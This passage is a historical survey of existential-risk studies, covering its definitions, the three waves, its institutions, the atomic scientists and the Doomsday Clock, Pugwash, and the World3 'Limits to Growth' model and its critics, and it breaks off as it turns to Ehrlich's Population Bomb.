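# The History and Institutions of Existential-Risk Studies

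## What existential-risk studies is, and how people came to think humanity could end

Existential-risk studies is the research field that deals with events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its researchers treat nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence as one class of risk, and ask how likely each is, how bad it would be and what people could do about it. The name is recent and not quite settled. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020 by two of its researchers, list "Existential Risk Research" and "Existential Risk Mitigation" as alternatives. They date the field as a single subject to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*. People had worried about human extinction for some two centuries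 before that, but for most of earlier history hardly anyone thought it possible.

### Definitions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could happen even if people survived, for example if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, or if a worldwide tyranny lasted for good. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a global scale, including disasters from which humanity could recover.

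A catastrophe is existential, rather than only global, if humanity cannot recover from it. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would be an existential catastrophe. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, but humanity recovered, so it was at most a global catastrophe. Bostrom applied the same test to politics. A Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible, but he classed it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually get over it.

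Most authors treat existential risks as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks, though usage varies. Seth Baum (2015), co-founder of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, explained to puzzled effective altruists that his institute uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what others call existential risk. According to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the technology-ethics institute IEET, authors more often use "existential risk" to mean only extinction, leaving out the loss of potential.

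The widest disagreement is over how many deaths make a catastrophe global. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book they edited, Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) noted in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not count and a pandemic that killed 10 million would, but they saw no need for an exact line in between. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation chose 10% of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. In 2022 the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues chose 25%, and also required severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply.

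Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, call the first two figures arbitrary. The choice of threshold still determines which events count. The 1918 pandemic easily exceeds the 10-million threshold but not the 10% one, since even 100 million deaths would have been only 5.4% of the people then alive. Covid-19, with about 7 million recorded deaths, falls short of 10 million as well, though upper estimates of 20 million exceed it.

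Part of the trouble is that none of these numbers marks a natural boundary. Authors also use the number for different purposes. Kemp's group wanted a category without historical precedent, so they set the threshold above what the Black Death might have reached. Others distrust death counts altogether. In 2014 Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh defined a global catastrophe as one that exceeds the resilience of the global human system. This definition is closer to what people care about, because one society might survive a death toll that would ruin another. But it gives no figure, and nobody knows in advance how much the system can withstand. Death counts also can't measure lost potential, since permanent stagnation need not kill anyone.

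A moral disagreement about what makes extinction bad underlies the arithmetic. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Peter Singer, writing with Matt Wage, argued that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of all future generations. If they are right, the step from 25% of people dead to everyone dead is far worse than the step from nobody dead to 25%. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who also works in philosophy and public policy, thinks extinction would be bad because of the harm to living people. On that view the two steps differ only in degree, and there is much less reason to treat existential risks as a separate class. Philosophers who do want a separate class disagree about how to define it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether to define the worst outcomes by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures,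 weighted by their probability.

### How extinction became thinkable

Stories about the end of the world are very old, but nearly all of them have survivors. The Mesopotamian flood story, familiar from the Bible as Noah's, spares two people, and other religious accounts continue in an afterlife or a new cosmic cycle. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sharply distinguishes apocalypse from extinction, according to the podcast Hear This Idea's summary of his work, *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. "Apocalypse" derives from words for unveiling. In an apocalypse, a god ends the world on purpose and passes judgement on it, and conscious life usually continues somewhere better. Extinction would involve no revelation or judgement. It would most likely be an accident, perhaps an avoidable one, and the rest of the universe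 would go on without people.

In his account, scripture was only part of the obstacle, because for most of Western history educated people also assumed that nothing of value could disappear for good. Aristotle supposed that each art and science had probably reached its height and perished infinitely many times, so whatever humanity lost would return. Others believed that intelligent life was everywhere in the universe, which made its disappearance from Earth a local loss. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle described neighbouring worlds full of human-like beings, and as late as 1781 Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants.

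Beard and Torres give four reasons why the idea of human extinction came so late, and the oldest concerns fossils. Medieval scholars had taken fossils for "jokes of nature", minerals that happened to look like animals. Later naturalists accepted that they were the remains of living things, but one of them, John Ray, insisted that the unfamiliar species must survive in some unexplored region. In a paper that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk* dates to 1800, the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, not living elephants. Animals that large were unlikely to have remained undiscovered, so his findings made Ray's view very hard to maintain and indicated that species could die out.

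That did not yet suggest that humans could die out, because most scientists placed them outside nature. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) treated humans as part of nature, a species with the same kind of history as the rest. Meanwhile, religious accounts of humanity's fate, which had been almost the only ones until the 19th century, were losing influence. Beard and Torres date the start of a widely atheist age to as late as the 1960s.

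The idea of human extinction still lacked a physical cause. The second law of thermodynamics provided one in the early 1850s, because it implied that the sun and stars would eventually run down. By 1870 the American geologist Alexander Winchell was describing the last man gazing on a frozen Earth. But nobody can do anything about a death by cold millions of years away, so it is a poor subject for a field about risk. Scientists did not agree on any other way everyone could die until the second half of the 20th century, after the atomic scientists of 1945 had begun to organise against the weapon they had built. They took even longer to accept natural catastrophes as a cause, because the prevailing scientific view since about the 1850s had been that global catastrophes do not happen. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked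 the sunlight, and the identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 convinced most scientists.

Moynihan would add the mathematics of probability. An observer can count how often a roulette wheel comes up red, but humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no frequency to count. Thomas Bayes's 18th-century rule opened the way to treating a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about something that has never happened and revise as evidence comes in. Present-day estimates in the field depend on this way of treating probability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for example, was reporting a considered belief when he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six.

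Poets and novelists imagined human extinction before Darwin, so the four conditions Beard and Torres list do not quite work as strict preconditions for the idea. They better explain why scientists came to accept it than how anyone first had it. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816), probably a response to the gloom after the eruption of Mount Tambora, imagines a lifeless Earth. Byron also wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. He was more or less joking, but he was treating the end of the world as an engineering problem rather than a divine judgement. In *The Last Man* (1826), by his friend Mary Shelley, plague and other disasters kill everyone but the narrator by the end of the 21st century.

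People were slow to accept that humanity could go extinct. H. G. Wells, whose time traveller visits a cold and nearly dead Earth in *The Time Machine* (1895), also wrote an essay called "The Extinction of Man". In it he complained that, decades after Cuvier and Darwin, any London reviewer would still tell a novelist that the theme was impossible. He blamed the general disbelief on human egotism. Moral thinking about extinction had moved a little faster. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already written that letting humanity die out would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view.

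### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the history of existential-risk studies since 2002 into three waves, which differ in their values, their methods, and how they define and classify risks.

The first wave of existential-risk studies grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities far beyond their biological limits. Its founders expected gene editing, molecular machines and superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks) to help bring about an enormous and splendid future, but they thought the same inventions might kill everybody. They also relied on a form of utilitarianism in which more happy lives make a better universe, so losing the future would mean losing almost everything of value. They sorted dangers by primary cause and traced the steps from each cause to disaster, looking for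 a step that could be prevented.

The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. It grew after 2009 and brought the field money and recruits. Many of its members had no prior commitment to transhumanism. They adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, because they reasoned that most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born. They chose among dangers by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one was, and many settled on AI and engineered pandemics, where an extra researcher seemed to matter more than in climate change.

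Researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy make up much of the third wave. They doubt that a catastrophe usually has one main cause, and they study how a moderate shock can spread through fragile systems. They are also less inclined to agree on an ethical theory or to want one.

Volcanoes show the difference in practice. Ord, a leading effective altruist, put the chance that a supervolcano causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10,000, which makes volcanoes a low priority. Lara Mani and colleagues at Cambridge looked instead at volcanoes' locations, and in 2021 identified "pinch points" where a much smaller eruption could cut shipping lanes and submarine cables together. Mani and Michael Cassidy later put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6. Ord's figure is the chance that an eruption destroys humanity's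 long-term potential, while Mani and Cassidy's is the chance that a very large eruption happens. Sundaram and Mani nonetheless cite the gap between the two as evidence that Ord's is a wild underestimate.

The three-wave scheme is one account, written by participants in the field. Beard and Torres class Torres's own papers as third-wave work, and they criticise the third wave less than the other two. They acknowledge that the waves are not cohesive groups, that scholars move between them, and that the later waves have not replaced the earlier ones. Even sympathetic readers have trouble with the boundaries. Sundaram and Mani, in their summary of the scheme, put Bostrom's early transhumanist work in the second wave, while Beard and Torres put it in the first. The scheme works well enough as a rough guide to when different arguments were gaining ground.

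### Founding dates of the main institutions

Secondary accounts disagree about when some of the field's organisations began, so the dates below follow each body's own pages. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is harder to date because its own pages give different starting points. Sundaram and Mani, who work there, give 2011. *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021) counts from a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi ten years earlier between the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. But according to the centre's *About us* page, the founders set out their plan in 2012. They announced it that November, before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. The list uses 2012, the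 year of the public launch.

- **2005:** Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford. Nick Bostrom founded it, at first for three years. It closed on 16 April 2024.
- **2011:** Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an independent think tank. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis.
- **2012:** Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge. Price and Tallinn founded it with the astronomer Martin Rees.
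- **2014:** Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants and campaigns. Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives May 2014 for both its founding and its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

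## Atomic scientists and the first organisations devoted to global catastrophe

The first organisations concerned with global catastrophe are sixty years older than the Future of Humanity Institute. They grew out of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some of the project's scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere, but they quickly dismissed the idea, as Beard and Bronson recount in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023). They worried for much longer about how governments would use the bomb.

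### The Chicago scientists go public

Manhattan Project physicists produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction at the University of Chicago in 1942. Many of them then left for Los Alamos and other laboratories to develop the weapon, and those who stayed began to discuss its consequences. In June 1945 a group of them completed the Franck report, which predicted a dangerous and costly arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. Kennette Benedict, who later ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that the scientists did not claim any right to make policy, but they knew better than almost anyone what the bomb would do and thought that citizens with such knowledge had a duty to share it.

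The report did not stop the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and the scientists turned to the public. In September they founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. About 200 people joined, roughly 90% of the laboratory's scientists, according to the American Institute of Physics. In December Eugene Rabinowitch and Hyman Goldsmith started the group's newsletter, which became the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The *Bulletin* now lists Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer among its founders, but the archive description in the University at Albany's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1945-1973* credits only the two editors. Einstein later founded the *Bulletin*'s board of sponsors, a group of eminent scientists who lend their names and advice.

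The Chicago group also leased an office in Washington with colleagues from Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Manhattan, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. This joint venture became the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation lobbied politicians, while the Bulletin tried to educate the public, because its founders believed that politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure.

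The atomic scientists first campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and this is the easiest of their successes to identify. Congress set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, after the scientists lobbied hard against a bill that would have given the military a larger part. They failed to achieve their larger aim of international control. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the arms race that the Franck report had predicted was under way.

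Subscriptions and grants paid for most of the Bulletin's work, with help from the University of Chicago, but there was seldom enough money. According to Associations Now (2018), the magazine's success sometimes endangered its funding, and it was in trouble by 1964, soon after the first nuclear test-ban treaty. Benedict had recommended grants to the Bulletin while working at the MacArthur Foundation, and became its executive director in 2005. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (2025), an interview by the magazine's editor, John Mecklin, she recalled being unsure how to pay the staff the following month and telephoning ten people to ask each for $3,000. MacArthur, the Carnegie Corporation, the Lounsbery Foundation and NATO later gave grants.

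### The Doomsday Clock

Goldsmith commissioned the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband was a Manhattan Project physicist, to create a cover for the Bulletin's June 1947 issue, its first as a magazine. She drew a clock face with the hands near midnight to suggest that little time remained to bring atomic weapons under control. She chose seven minutes to midnight because it looked right on the page.

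The clock was only a picture until 1949, when Rabinowitch responded to the Soviet nuclear test by moving the hand to three minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's own table, in *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, gives three minutes for that year, though some later accounts, including that of Beard and Torres, give five. Until his death in 1973, Rabinowitch decided every change after talking to scientists and officials in many countries. The board of directors then took over. In 2008 the Bulletin split that board in two, leaving money and management to a Governing Board and the Clock to a Science and Security Board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate and new technologies.

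The specialists meet in June and November and announce any change in January. According to CNN (2018), they ask whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than a year ago, and how the present compares with the whole period since the Clock began. They also consult the board of sponsors. *Doomsday Clockwork* (Benedict, 2015; reposted by the peace network Transcend) lists the evidence the specialists consider, such as the number and type of nuclear weapons, atmospheric carbon dioxide levels, ocean acidity, the rate of sea-level rise, and whether governments are keeping their agreements. They weigh this evidence using judgement, not a formula.

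In 2007 the Bulletin began to consider climate change, the life sciences and other emerging technologies when setting the Clock. Some board members objected that the wider remit would dilute the message about nuclear weapons, and the Chicago Tribune agreed. Benedict replied that the founders had always been interested in dangerous technology of every kind. The back issues partly support her, with an article on deliberate climate modification in 1961 and a cover story on global warming in 1978, but for sixty years the Clock itself had followed mainly the danger of nuclear war. AI came in under the heading "disruptive technologies", which Mecklin, who joined in 2011, saw as an opening to cover it. The Future of Life Institute has since given the magazine significant funding for a year of reporting on AI.

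These are the main settings in the Bulletin's table:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First magazine cover |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-collapse of US–Soviet dialogue |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
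| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Leaders' failure to act on nuclear and climate risk |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and collapsing agreements |

The present setting of 85 seconds is the closest to midnight so far. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (January 2026), the board cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It also cited record carbon dioxide levels, the use of AI by armed forces, and the possible creation of "mirror life", synthetic bacteria that would be built from mirror-image molecules and might evade natural defences.

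### Whether the Clock measures anything

Critics are right, strictly speaking, that the Clock measures nothing. A minute on it does not correspond to any probability or number of years, and its starting point was chosen for layout reasons. The hand stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and again in 2002.

Benedict replies that the Clock is a metaphor, not a forecast. She compares the board to a doctor who looks at test results, listens to the patient and then gives an opinion. She says the hand did not move in 1962 because the crisis was short and the Bulletin knew too little about it at the time. Her successor, Rachel Bronson, told The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock* that each setting is a judgement about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years.

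This is a fair answer to people who treat the Clock as a failed prediction, but it works less well for comparisons across decades. In 2020 the board announced that the world was more dangerous than at any time in the Cold War. The old settings can't support that claim, because different people chose them for different purposes, mostly with only nuclear war in mind. The Clock is much easier to defend as an informed opinion about whether the past year went well or badly.

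Others object to the board's politics. In *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020), a Heritage Foundation analyst blamed the Clock's advance on an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events" that treated the United States as the main source of instability. Benedict had answered this kind of complaint in 2015 by saying that human survival is not a political agenda. But people who all want to survive still disagree about whether missile defence makes war less likely. She also said that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as toward it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats. By the Bulletin's table, the hand had by then moved toward midnight 13 times and away 8 times, and all six moves since have been toward it. The table is still evidence against a simple charge of party bias, because six of the eight moves away from midnight came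 under Republican presidents.

More than 2,000 media outlets covered the Doomsday Clock's 2015 announcement, according to the University of Chicago. This coverage shows that the Clock works as publicity, which was its original purpose, but it is not evidence that any government changed its policy.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

Hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, changed what the scientists were warning about. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Einstein signed shortly before he died. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, killing a minority at once and most people slowly, through radioactive fallout. Another signatory, the geneticist Hermann Muller, had discovered that radiation causes mutations. The manifesto did not mention nuclear winter, which scientists first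 proposed in the 1980s. The signatories came from both sides of the Cold War's political divide and asked scientists to meet and assess the danger together.

Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, arranged the first such meeting in 1957. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it and offered a house in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs their name. Twenty-two people came, including Americans and Soviets. They attended as individuals and talked in private, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments to them. Many also advised their governments and could pass on the ideas they found persuasive.

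Beard and Bronson credit the Pugwash conferences with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Other accounts add the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Much of this credit comes from people close to the movement. Bronson ran the Bulletin, and Rabinowitch, a major organiser of Pugwash, also set the Clock. When the Bulletin moved the hand back from two minutes to midnight to seven in 1960, it named the conferences among its reasons.

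The claim that Pugwash helped bring about the test ban is the weaker of the two most common claims about its influence. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over how to detect secret underground explosions, since the Soviet side suspected that foreign inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, scientists from both countries suggested using sealed automatic instruments to record earth tremors without inspectors present. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea, but the governments still could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed left underground tests legal. Pugwash's clearest contribution therefore concerned a problem that the treaty avoided. Fear caused by the Cuban crisis and public anger about fallout also pushed the governments towards a treaty.

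The evidence that scientists influenced policy is stronger for missile defence. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet leaders at first found this argument perverse, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending such systems as moral, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit them. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has studied these contacts, concluded that they helped change Soviet policy. They were not the only cause, since missile defences were also expensive and worked poorly, and the prospect of a better American system gave Moscow a reason to bargain.

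Pugwash seems to have carried ideas between governments that had few other ways to discuss them, and to have made some agreements easier to reach, though nobody can show that a particular treaty would have failed without it. Rotblat and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms, but the award does not imply that those efforts caused the treaties.

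### The Union of Concerned Scientists and the missing subject

Faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969, during the Vietnam War, to protest the military use of research. Member donations and foundation grants have funded it. It worked on environmental problems as well as weapons, and became known for technical criticism of reactor safety and missile defence. In 1992 it published a one-page "Warning to Humanity" about environmental damage, which some 1,700 scientists signed. As with the Clock, its effect on public debate is easier to see than its effect on any one decision.

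Existential-risk studies inherited from these bodies the belief that scientists who understand a danger have a duty to warn of it, and the practice of private meetings between people from rival states. Some people were also involved in both. Martin Rees was a sponsor of the Bulletin and hosted the London half of its 2007 Clock announcement, five years before the launch of the Cambridge centre he co-founded.

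None of the early organisations made all such dangers a single subject of research, although Rabinowitch had seen the need for something wider. He wrote that the founders expected the atomic bomb to be only the first of many dangerous gifts from modern science. But the Bulletin did not widen the Clock's remit until 2007, five years after Bostrom's paper on existential risks, and it still did not rank the dangers. Asked in 2015 whether nuclear weapons or climate change was the greater threat, Benedict compared the question to arguing in a burning house over whether it would be better to die from smoke or a falling beam. How the dangers compare became a central question for researchers deciding which to work on first.

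## Global computer models and forecasts of environmental collapse

The atomic scientists relied on judgement when they warned of catastrophe, but others working on Cold War problems tried to calculate what would happen. One of them was Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) included a table that matched numbers of American dead to the time the economy would need to recover. It gave one year for two million deaths and a hundred years for 160 million. These figures were guesses, since nobody had fought such a war, but other people could now dispute each one.

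Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on air defence systems in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Computers in these systems took in radar reports and guided the response, and each action changed the situation that the next one had to address. Engineers call this circular cause and effect "feedback". From 1956 he applied the same approach to factories, and later to cities, under the name "system dynamics". According to Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, Forrester found that managers could describe their organisations well but could not foresee how the parts would behave together. He thought a computer would predict this better, and in 1970 he got the chance to model the whole world.

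### The Club of Rome and its book

In April 1968, Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist with posts at Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty scientists, economists, officials and business people from ten countries. The Club of Rome grew out of that meeting. Its members thought that poverty, pollution, sprawling cities and the world's other problems were too connected for governments to solve one at a time. Jay Forrester of MIT spoke to them in Bern in June 1970 and had a first world model ready within weeks. The Volkswagen Foundation then paid $250,000 for a study at MIT, which Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows directed with a team of seventeen.

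Forrester published a second version of his model, World2, in *World Dynamics* (1971). Meadows's team enlarged it into World3, and *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) described the results for general readers without the equations. The team concluded that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. They thought people could avoid this by deliberately holding population and industrial capital steady.

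*The Limits to Growth* was launched with unusual publicity for a scientific report. Its publisher, a new Washington research group called Potomac Associates, hired a public relations firm and arranged a symposium for 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution on 2 March 1972, with money from Xerox. The full technical report took another two and a half years. Some critics saw drafts of it, but Hecox thought the delay exposed the modellers to the charge of seeking publicity without scrutiny. The book eventually sold more than 10 million copies in 28 languages, according to Dartmouth.

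### How World3 works

World3 treats the world as a single unit, without countries, wars or politics. It starts in 1900 and calculates, step by step, how five main quantities change.

| Quantity | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Births | Deaths |
| Industrial output | Investment in factories and machines | Wear and tear; costlier resources |
| Food | Farm machinery, fertiliser, new farmland | Soil erosion, pollution |
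| Non-renewable resources | Nothing | Industrial production |
| Pollution | Industry and farming | Natural absorption |

Two reinforcing loops drive the growth. More people have more children, who later have children of their own, and factories make machines that go into more factories. Balancing loops counteract it. If population outgrows food, for instance, each person has less to eat, the death rate rises, and population falls. The loops also affect one another. Industrial output provides schools, clinics and contraception as well as tractors, so growing wealth first lengthens lives and, after a long delay, reduces births.

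The modellers had good data for some of these links and almost none for others. They did not know how global pollution would affect lifespans, so they drew several possible curves and tried each one. They chose a curve on which pollution at ten times the 1970 level has hardly any effect and pollution at a hundred times that level has a large one. They defended such guesses by arguing that the structure of the loops matters more than the exact numbers.

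In the "standard run", the modellers assumed that the world would continue to work as it had since 1900. Population and industry grow exponentially, and in 1970 about 95% of the original resources are still in the ground, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Then the easily mined deposits run down. Industry must put more and more of its capital into extraction, which leaves less for new factories, until investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out. Industrial output falls, and food production falls too because farms have come to depend on industrial fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Population keeps rising for a while because a young population goes on having children, but then hunger and failing health services push up the death rate.

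A growing system can also approach a limit smoothly and level off. World3 overshoots because the effects of growth arrive after people have already built the factories and had the children. It then declines instead of settling back to the limit, because the growth has used up some of what supported it. When the modellers doubled the resources, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead. They wrote that the timing meant little and left the vertical scales off their graphs. They claimed to know the shape of the curve, much as anyone can say that a ball thrown upwards will come down without knowing where it will land.

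The book's figures for chromium show why a larger stock buys so little time. Known reserves were about 775 million tonnes, and the world mined 1.85 million tonnes a year, so at constant use the reserves would last about 420 years. But use was growing by 2.6% a year. Let *r* be the growth rate, *s* the lifetime in years at constant use, and *T* the lifetime with growing use. Total use over *T* years, measured in years' worth of present consumption, is (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. The stock runs out when this equals *s*, which gives:

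*T* = ln(*rs* + 1) / *r*

With *r* = 0.026 and *s* = 420, *rs* + 1 is about 11.9, its natural logarithm is about 2.48, and *T* comes to 95 years. Five times as much chromium would last 2,100 years at constant use but 154 years with growing use, only 59 years longer than the original supply.

This formula assumes that nobody uses less as the ore gets scarce. The team knew this was unrealistic, and in a fuller simulation they let the price of chromium rise so that manufacturers switched to other metals. Mining then lasted 125 years, or 145 if the reserves doubled. The book presented its shortest figures, such as 9 years for gold and 20 for petroleum, as arithmetic on known reserves and printed longer figures beside them. Critics have often unfairly quoted the short figures as failed predictions. Known reserves are a poor guide to what is in the ground, though, since mining companies have little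 reason to look for ore they won't need for decades.

### The critics of 1973

*Models of Doom*, by H. S. D. Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex, examined World3 sector by sector, using an early copy of the technical material. The group objected to treating lead, pesticides and radioactive waste as one substance called pollution. Two of them thought this distracted from urgent local problems that people could still solve. The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that people change their institutions when conditions become intolerable, which World3 could not represent. The group also ran the model with resource supplies and pollution control improving by a percent or two every year, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

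In a reply that the Sussex group printed in the same book, the MIT team argued that these improvements would have to come in every sector at once, on time and at little cost. They saw no objective way to settle what was partly a disagreement about human beings. They had a point, but it also weakens their own conclusion. Whether World3 collapses depends largely on whether technology is assumed to improve faster than demand grows, and running the model could not show which assumption was right. The modellers had allowed for technology mostly as one-off gains, such as a cut in pollution to a quarter of its former rate, which steady growth will always overtake.

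The economist William Nordhaus criticised Forrester's World2 in a 1973 paper, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", though Ugo Bardi, who defends the Meadows study, reads the paper as an attack on that study too. In an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*, Nordhaus said that Forrester assumed population would grow faster as people became richer, when almost every study had found the opposite. In a simplified version of the model, changing that one assumption led to greater affluence than ever before. He also said that Forrester left out technical progress, although output per unit of labour, capital and land had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. The model had no prices either, so the people in it kept using resources at the same rate until the resources ran out, like "dumb lemmings". In the paper, as quoted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), he accused Forrester of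 lacking humility for predicting 130 years ahead.

Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one equation out of context, and that population growth in the complete model did slow as people got richer. Nordhaus's objection applies even less to World3, where rising output lowers the birth rate. The criticisms about technology and prices were much harder to answer. Even at RAND, where Kahn had made his own bold calculations, Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated their model's suitability as a policy tool.

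Other critics objected less to the model than to its remedy, a halt to growth. They saw this as a comfortable idea for the rich and a disaster for countries whose main problem was hunger. The modellers replied that existing growth was not making the world more equal, and that only population and capital would have to stay constant, while education, research and leisure could keep expanding. But they did not explain how the world would make the transition or who would bear the burden.

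The dispute revived in 1992, when three of the original authors published an update, *Beyond the Limits*. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) found few changes in the model and one startling recommendation, an average industrial output of $350 per person per year, which the book equated with South Korea's level. South Korea's actual income was about $7,190 per person. Dennis Meadows told Nordhaus that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that it was still too low by a factor of eleven. By then Nordhaus had softened his view of the wider question. He thought markets and new technology would cope with scarce minerals, but he was not confident they would cope with waste and pollution, because people can usually pollute without paying for it.

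### Comparing World3 with what happened

In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington 2021) added about two more decades of data and a fourth scenario, with doubled resources. The two best fits were now the doubled-resources run, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and a run with very rapid technical progress, in which output declines but society does not collapse. In both, growth stops within roughly a decade or two of 2020.

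In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues used a computer to adjust the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 repeatedly until its output came closer to recorded data. The largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. The new run shows the same pattern of overshoot and collapse as the old one, but most peaks are higher and come a few years later.

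These studies show that a simple model from 1972 followed the broad course of growth well for several decades, which is more than its early critics expected. They are much weaker evidence that a collapse will follow. The scenarios all rise together at first and separate only around the present, so data from the growth period are little help in predicting a later decline. Nebel's team also kept the model's structure, which is what produces the collapse.

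The baseline run of the 1992 update allows a sharper test. According to Nordhaus, food output per person in that run peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Actual output per person kept rising. The modellers could say that they never meant the dates literally, but then it is hard to see what result before 2100 would count against them.

### The Population Bomb and the bet on metals

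The biologist Paul Ehrlich was far less cautious about dates. He wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with his wife, Anne, though only his name went on the cover. The book opens by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programmes. Ehrlich doubted that India could feed itself and supported a proposal to end food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving.

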